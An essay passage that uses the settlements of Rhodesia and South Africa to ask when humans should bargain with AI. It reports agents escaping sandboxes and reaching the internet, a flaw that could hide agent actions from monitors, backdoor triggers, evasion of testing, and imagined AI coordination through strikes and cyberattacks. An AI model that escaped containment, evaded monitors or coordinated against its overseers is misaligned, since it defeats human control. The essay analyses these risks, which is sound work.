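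The changes in the terms offered to Rhodesia are better evidence, because the population, the economy and the white leader stayed much the same from one offer to the next. They show that a declining minority's terms do not always get worse, since Britain's offers improved from 1966 to 1971. But terms can also collapse quickly, and a minority that waits for clear evidence of decline may, like Smith, get it only when the terms get worse.

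We can't make even this kind of comparison for South Africa, because the ANC never put one set of terms to Botha in 1985 and another to de Klerk in 1990. Nor does anybody know what it would have accepted in 2000 from a government that had held on. De Klerk's belief that whites would have done worse by then is plausible, given their shrinking numbers and the state of the economy. But we know from the talks only that his party, while still strong, got much less than it asked for.

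## Whether the argument applies to humans bargaining with AI

De Klerk argued for settling early partly because whites were a shrinking share of South Africa's population. Humans could one day be in a similar position. Humans now control the weapons, the property and the laws, but if computer programs developed minds of their own, they could soon greatly outnumber humans.

The comparison is useful only for questions of leverage and timing. It does not imply that AI systems now have the moral claims that black Rhodesians and South Africans had, or that humans hold power as unjustly as the white governments did. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to set out the problem, do not mention southern Africa, but they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy. They answer that some digital minds may differ enough from humans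 to justify different treatment, but that this would not excuse mistreating minds very like our own.

### How humans could become a minority

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can make their own decisions. Nobody knows whether any exist yet, but if they did, anyone with enough computers could copy them exactly and quickly. If there were a million of them and the number doubled every six months, they would outnumber eight billion humans in about six and a half years. By comparison, the white share of South Africa's population declined over decades.

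Digital minds might also need far fewer resources than humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so each human would use as much energy as 120 digital minds.

If each mind had one vote, digital minds would control taxes and property law. Humans could prevent this only by giving themselves privileged status or by limiting how many minds anyone could make. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such limits by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could duplicate themselves, for example, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies.

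### Why a tiny share might be enough

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a very rich future: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. If we add up everyone's welfare, and digital minds turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because 0.01 per cent of that future would still be far more than humans own today.

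Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour agreeing to the third division in advance, before anyone knows which side will prevail. It limits the damage if one's moral views are wrong, and it gives weight to several moral views at once. They also mention strategic reasons, which a calculation can illustrate. Suppose each side values total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, and the compromise is worth 90 to humans and 99.99 to digital minds. If humans have a chance p of winning a struggle for everything, the struggle is worth 100p to them, so they should prefer the compromise unless p is above 0.9. Digital minds should prefer it unless p is below 0.0001. Both sides gain from the deal even if humans have an 85 per cent chance of winning.

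In the earlier example of a minority and a majority, the minority's share fell in proportion to its strength. Humans bargaining with AI need so little that waiting might not worsen their terms much, provided they could still get a deal at all. Their main risk in waiting would be losing everything once their power was gone.

However, this wealth does not exist yet. The world now produces a little over $100 trillion a year, and 0.01 per cent of that would give each person about a dollar a year. Humans who accepted such a share today would depend entirely on future growth and on the digital minds' willingness to share it. Shulman and Bostrom think the main difficulty is finding an arrangement that prevents either side from "trampling the other ex post", meaning once the balance of power is clear.

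### Whether human power is decisive now

Developers can still stop training their most advanced models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted training on 1 October.

During the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some got out, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

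The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

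The pause is good evidence that a developer can still switch its systems off. It is weaker evidence that humans as a whole are in control, because it lasted only 11 days and OpenAI cannot stop its competitors. OpenAI also acted only after noticing a problem, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found could have kept it from noticing one.

Human power may therefore be decisive now but less secure than the white South African government's was in 1989. It may also decline faster. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster if AI systems improve themselves.

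Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. The claim that humans should settle while they are strong therefore matters most while AI is at roughly human level, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

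### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

In 1990 the ANC had leaders who could negotiate and followers who would mostly respect the result, but today's AI systems have no equivalent. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that existing systems generally cannot argue for or defend whatever interests they have, and would depend on human advocates. Systems have become much more capable since then, as OpenAI's tests showed. But OpenAI had told the agents in those tests to try to escape, so the results are evidence of what the agents can do, not of any common aim.

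Goldstein thinks AI systems could learn to act together in stages. They might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they could vote online, pay for their own protection, and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. He adds that they could fight without a government, by waging something like a guerrilla war inside existing countries. In that case AI and humanity might resemble "two ethnic groups occupying the same country". This is close to the southern African situation, though Goldstein is describing how a civil war might begin, not when a minority should settle.

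A present-day AI system could not bind its successors to an agreement. Its developer can replace it within months with a model that has different goals, and other companies' models would not be party to the agreement. Humans who settled with today's systems could repeat Ian Smith's mistake of settling with Bishop Muzorewa instead of the guerrillas.

On the other hand, humans help to decide the goals of the AI systems they will later bargain with. De Klerk had to deal with the ANC and its voters as they were, whereas developers choose how to train each new model. Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend, but if they could, doing so would be worth much more to humans than any promise from present systems.

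### Treaty bots

Humans would also face the commitment problem, and the speed of digital minds would make it worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have historically, but on the faster timescale of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a lifetime. If digital society ran a thousand times faster than ours, a guarantee like the one that protected Zimbabwe's white seats for seven years might last two and a half days.

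They suggest that AI could also make agreements far more durable. A "treaty bot" would be an AI built to enforce a particular agreement, such as one on minority rights. Its makers could copy it exactly, so every copy would be equally committed to the treaty. The Commonwealth troops in Rhodesia left once the new government was in place, but a treaty bot could stay as long as it had computers to run on. It could also interpret terms that are too vague for an ordinary contract. For many treaties, though, it would need at least human-level ability, so both sides would be trusting it with considerable power.

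Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for parties that distrust each other to build a bot. They could build it together and make sure that both understand how it works, but this fails if one party can hide a flaw from the other. Or the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it, which makes hidden flaws less likely to favour the more capable party. This fails if the less capable party cannot build a good enough bot.

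Both methods might work while humans can build and inspect AI at least as well as the systems they are dealing with. Later, humans would be the less capable party. Shulman told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is already very hard to rule out hidden loyalties in an AI someone else has built. A company or government can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal. He was discussing distrust between rival states and companies, but the difficulty would be greater if the suspected party were an AI more capable than humans.

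Shulman also suggests a partial remedy. Checking an argument can be easier than finding it, so AI owners might use a weaker model they trust to question a stronger one and catch its lies. If this worked, humans could verify some promises even after AIs had surpassed them. He hopes for research on such methods, which would help humans make a credible deal later, so that they would lose less by waiting.

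### Engineered consent

Another way to make the bargain last is to create digital minds that want to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom propose a population made up mostly of digital minds that live well, support the protection of humans, and pass this support on when they design their successors. Humans would then be a small minority, but most of the minds with power would support protecting them.

The moral objection is that the makers would be engineering consent. If a mind accepts human privileges because it was designed to, its agreement is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with shaping children. Most people accept that parents teach their values, but many would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to hold particular views that the child never had a chance to consider.

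They reply that parents can leave a human child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some goals for a digital mind and may as well choose ones with good results. They add that an engineered child might suffer from a conflict between the implanted desire and the rest of its personality, while a digital mind might not, especially if respect for humans took up only a small part of its life.

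These replies are more convincing when applied to a mild respect for human property than to a willingness to serve. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent cannot reliably protect digital minds. Market pressures might lead to one unusually obedient mind being copied until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". They also say that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

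A practical objection is that humans would need considerable control over AI goals to make such a bargain work. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to the 2023 paper, argues that compensation is a way of getting along with agents that want different things from us. It favours the split of 99.99 and 0.01 per cent, which it calls a great deal even with an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. But nobody knows how to "actually, knowably make that deal". If developers could give AI systems exactly the goals they intended, they would hardly need a bargain. Giving AI systems one lasting commitment to leave humans a small share may be easier, though nobody has shown that it is.

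### Rights that would make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), University of Houston law professor Peter Salib and his coauthor Goldstein look for a way to keep peace between humans and AI systems even if their goals differ. They assume that AI with human-level abilities will by default want things that humans do not, and they argue that existing law makes violent conflict between the two more likely.

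Their models treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose each side gets 60 if neither attacks and 20 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Attacking therefore raises a side's payoff from 60 to 80 if the other side is peaceful, and from 0 to 20 if the other side attacks, so both attack and each gets 20.

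*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes changing these incentives by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Corporations already have these rights. Giving AI systems only a right to be free from needless harm, as the law does for some animals, would have little effect. Contracts and property would let humans and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, so both would have something to lose by fighting.

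If trade added 30 to the value of peace for each side, peace would be worth 90 and a surprise attack only 80. Each side would then keep the peace if it expected the other to do so. But if it expected an attack, it would still attack, since it would get 20 rather than nothing. Trade would therefore make peace possible but not guarantee it.

White South Africans' skills and investment gave them some protection of this kind, but humans might have less to offer AIs. Shulman and Bostrom think competition could drive wages down to what it costs to run a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. If trade with humans added only 5 to the value of peace, peace would be worth 65, and attacking would again be worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein compare the effect of trade to the way economic ties discourage war between countries. The comparison is most convincing while each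 side still produces something the other cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

Goldstein's paper on war goes further and suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens or in a state of their own. Citizenship would be a much riskier concession for humans than property rights, because minds that can copy themselves could soon win every election. Something like Shulman and Bostrom's rule on sharing votes would need to be in place from the start.

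### Conceding before anyone understands the other side

Any of these rights could weaken human control before anyone knows what AI systems want. With property, they could buy computers, pay human allies or influence elections. Goldstein's own account of how AI could become able to fight a war includes systems that pool their money and AI corporations rich enough to rival states. He also proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would slow the shift in power without giving AI systems any property.

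A calculation shows when it would be better to wait. Let q be the chance that AI systems would keep an agreement. If they would, suppose settling now is worth 90 to humans and settling later 80. If they would not, settling now is worth nothing, while humans who wait, discover the danger and refuse to settle get 50. Settling now is worth 90q. Waiting is worth

80q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 30q

so humans should settle now only if q is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. The whites could at least judge the ANC by decades of statements and by Mandela's long talks with officials. Developers have much less to go on with a new model, particularly if it can recognise when they are testing it.

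Waiting helps only if humans learn enough before they lose the power to refuse. If they learned nothing and settled later anyway, they would get 80q instead of 90q. The advice to wait is therefore sound only if developers and governments use the time to find out what AI systems want and to make monitoring harder to evade.

Shulman makes a related argument that a pause in AI research would be worth much more once AI can speed up its own development, when two years instead of two months for safety work could matter enormously. An early voluntary pause might use up the political support for a later one and give an advantage to the companies that worry least about the risks. He is more supportive of a binding agreement among the great powers. His reasoning suggests that humans should not use their leverage before it can do the most good, though he was not discussing concessions to AI.

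Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the will to reverse them. This favours concessions that humans could later withdraw or enlarge. Humans could end a limited trial of AI contracts, just as P.W. Botha could have ended his secret talks with Mandela. Giving AI systems votes or control of an army would be harder to reverse, as legalising the ANC was.

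Under one of their proposals, humans would give up almost no leverage. They want developers to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the cost of running a system on this. Humans could then restrict AI now for safety and compensate it once the danger had passed. The *Comment* supports the idea but asks whether it is naive to hope that a different AI that had taken power would do the same for us.
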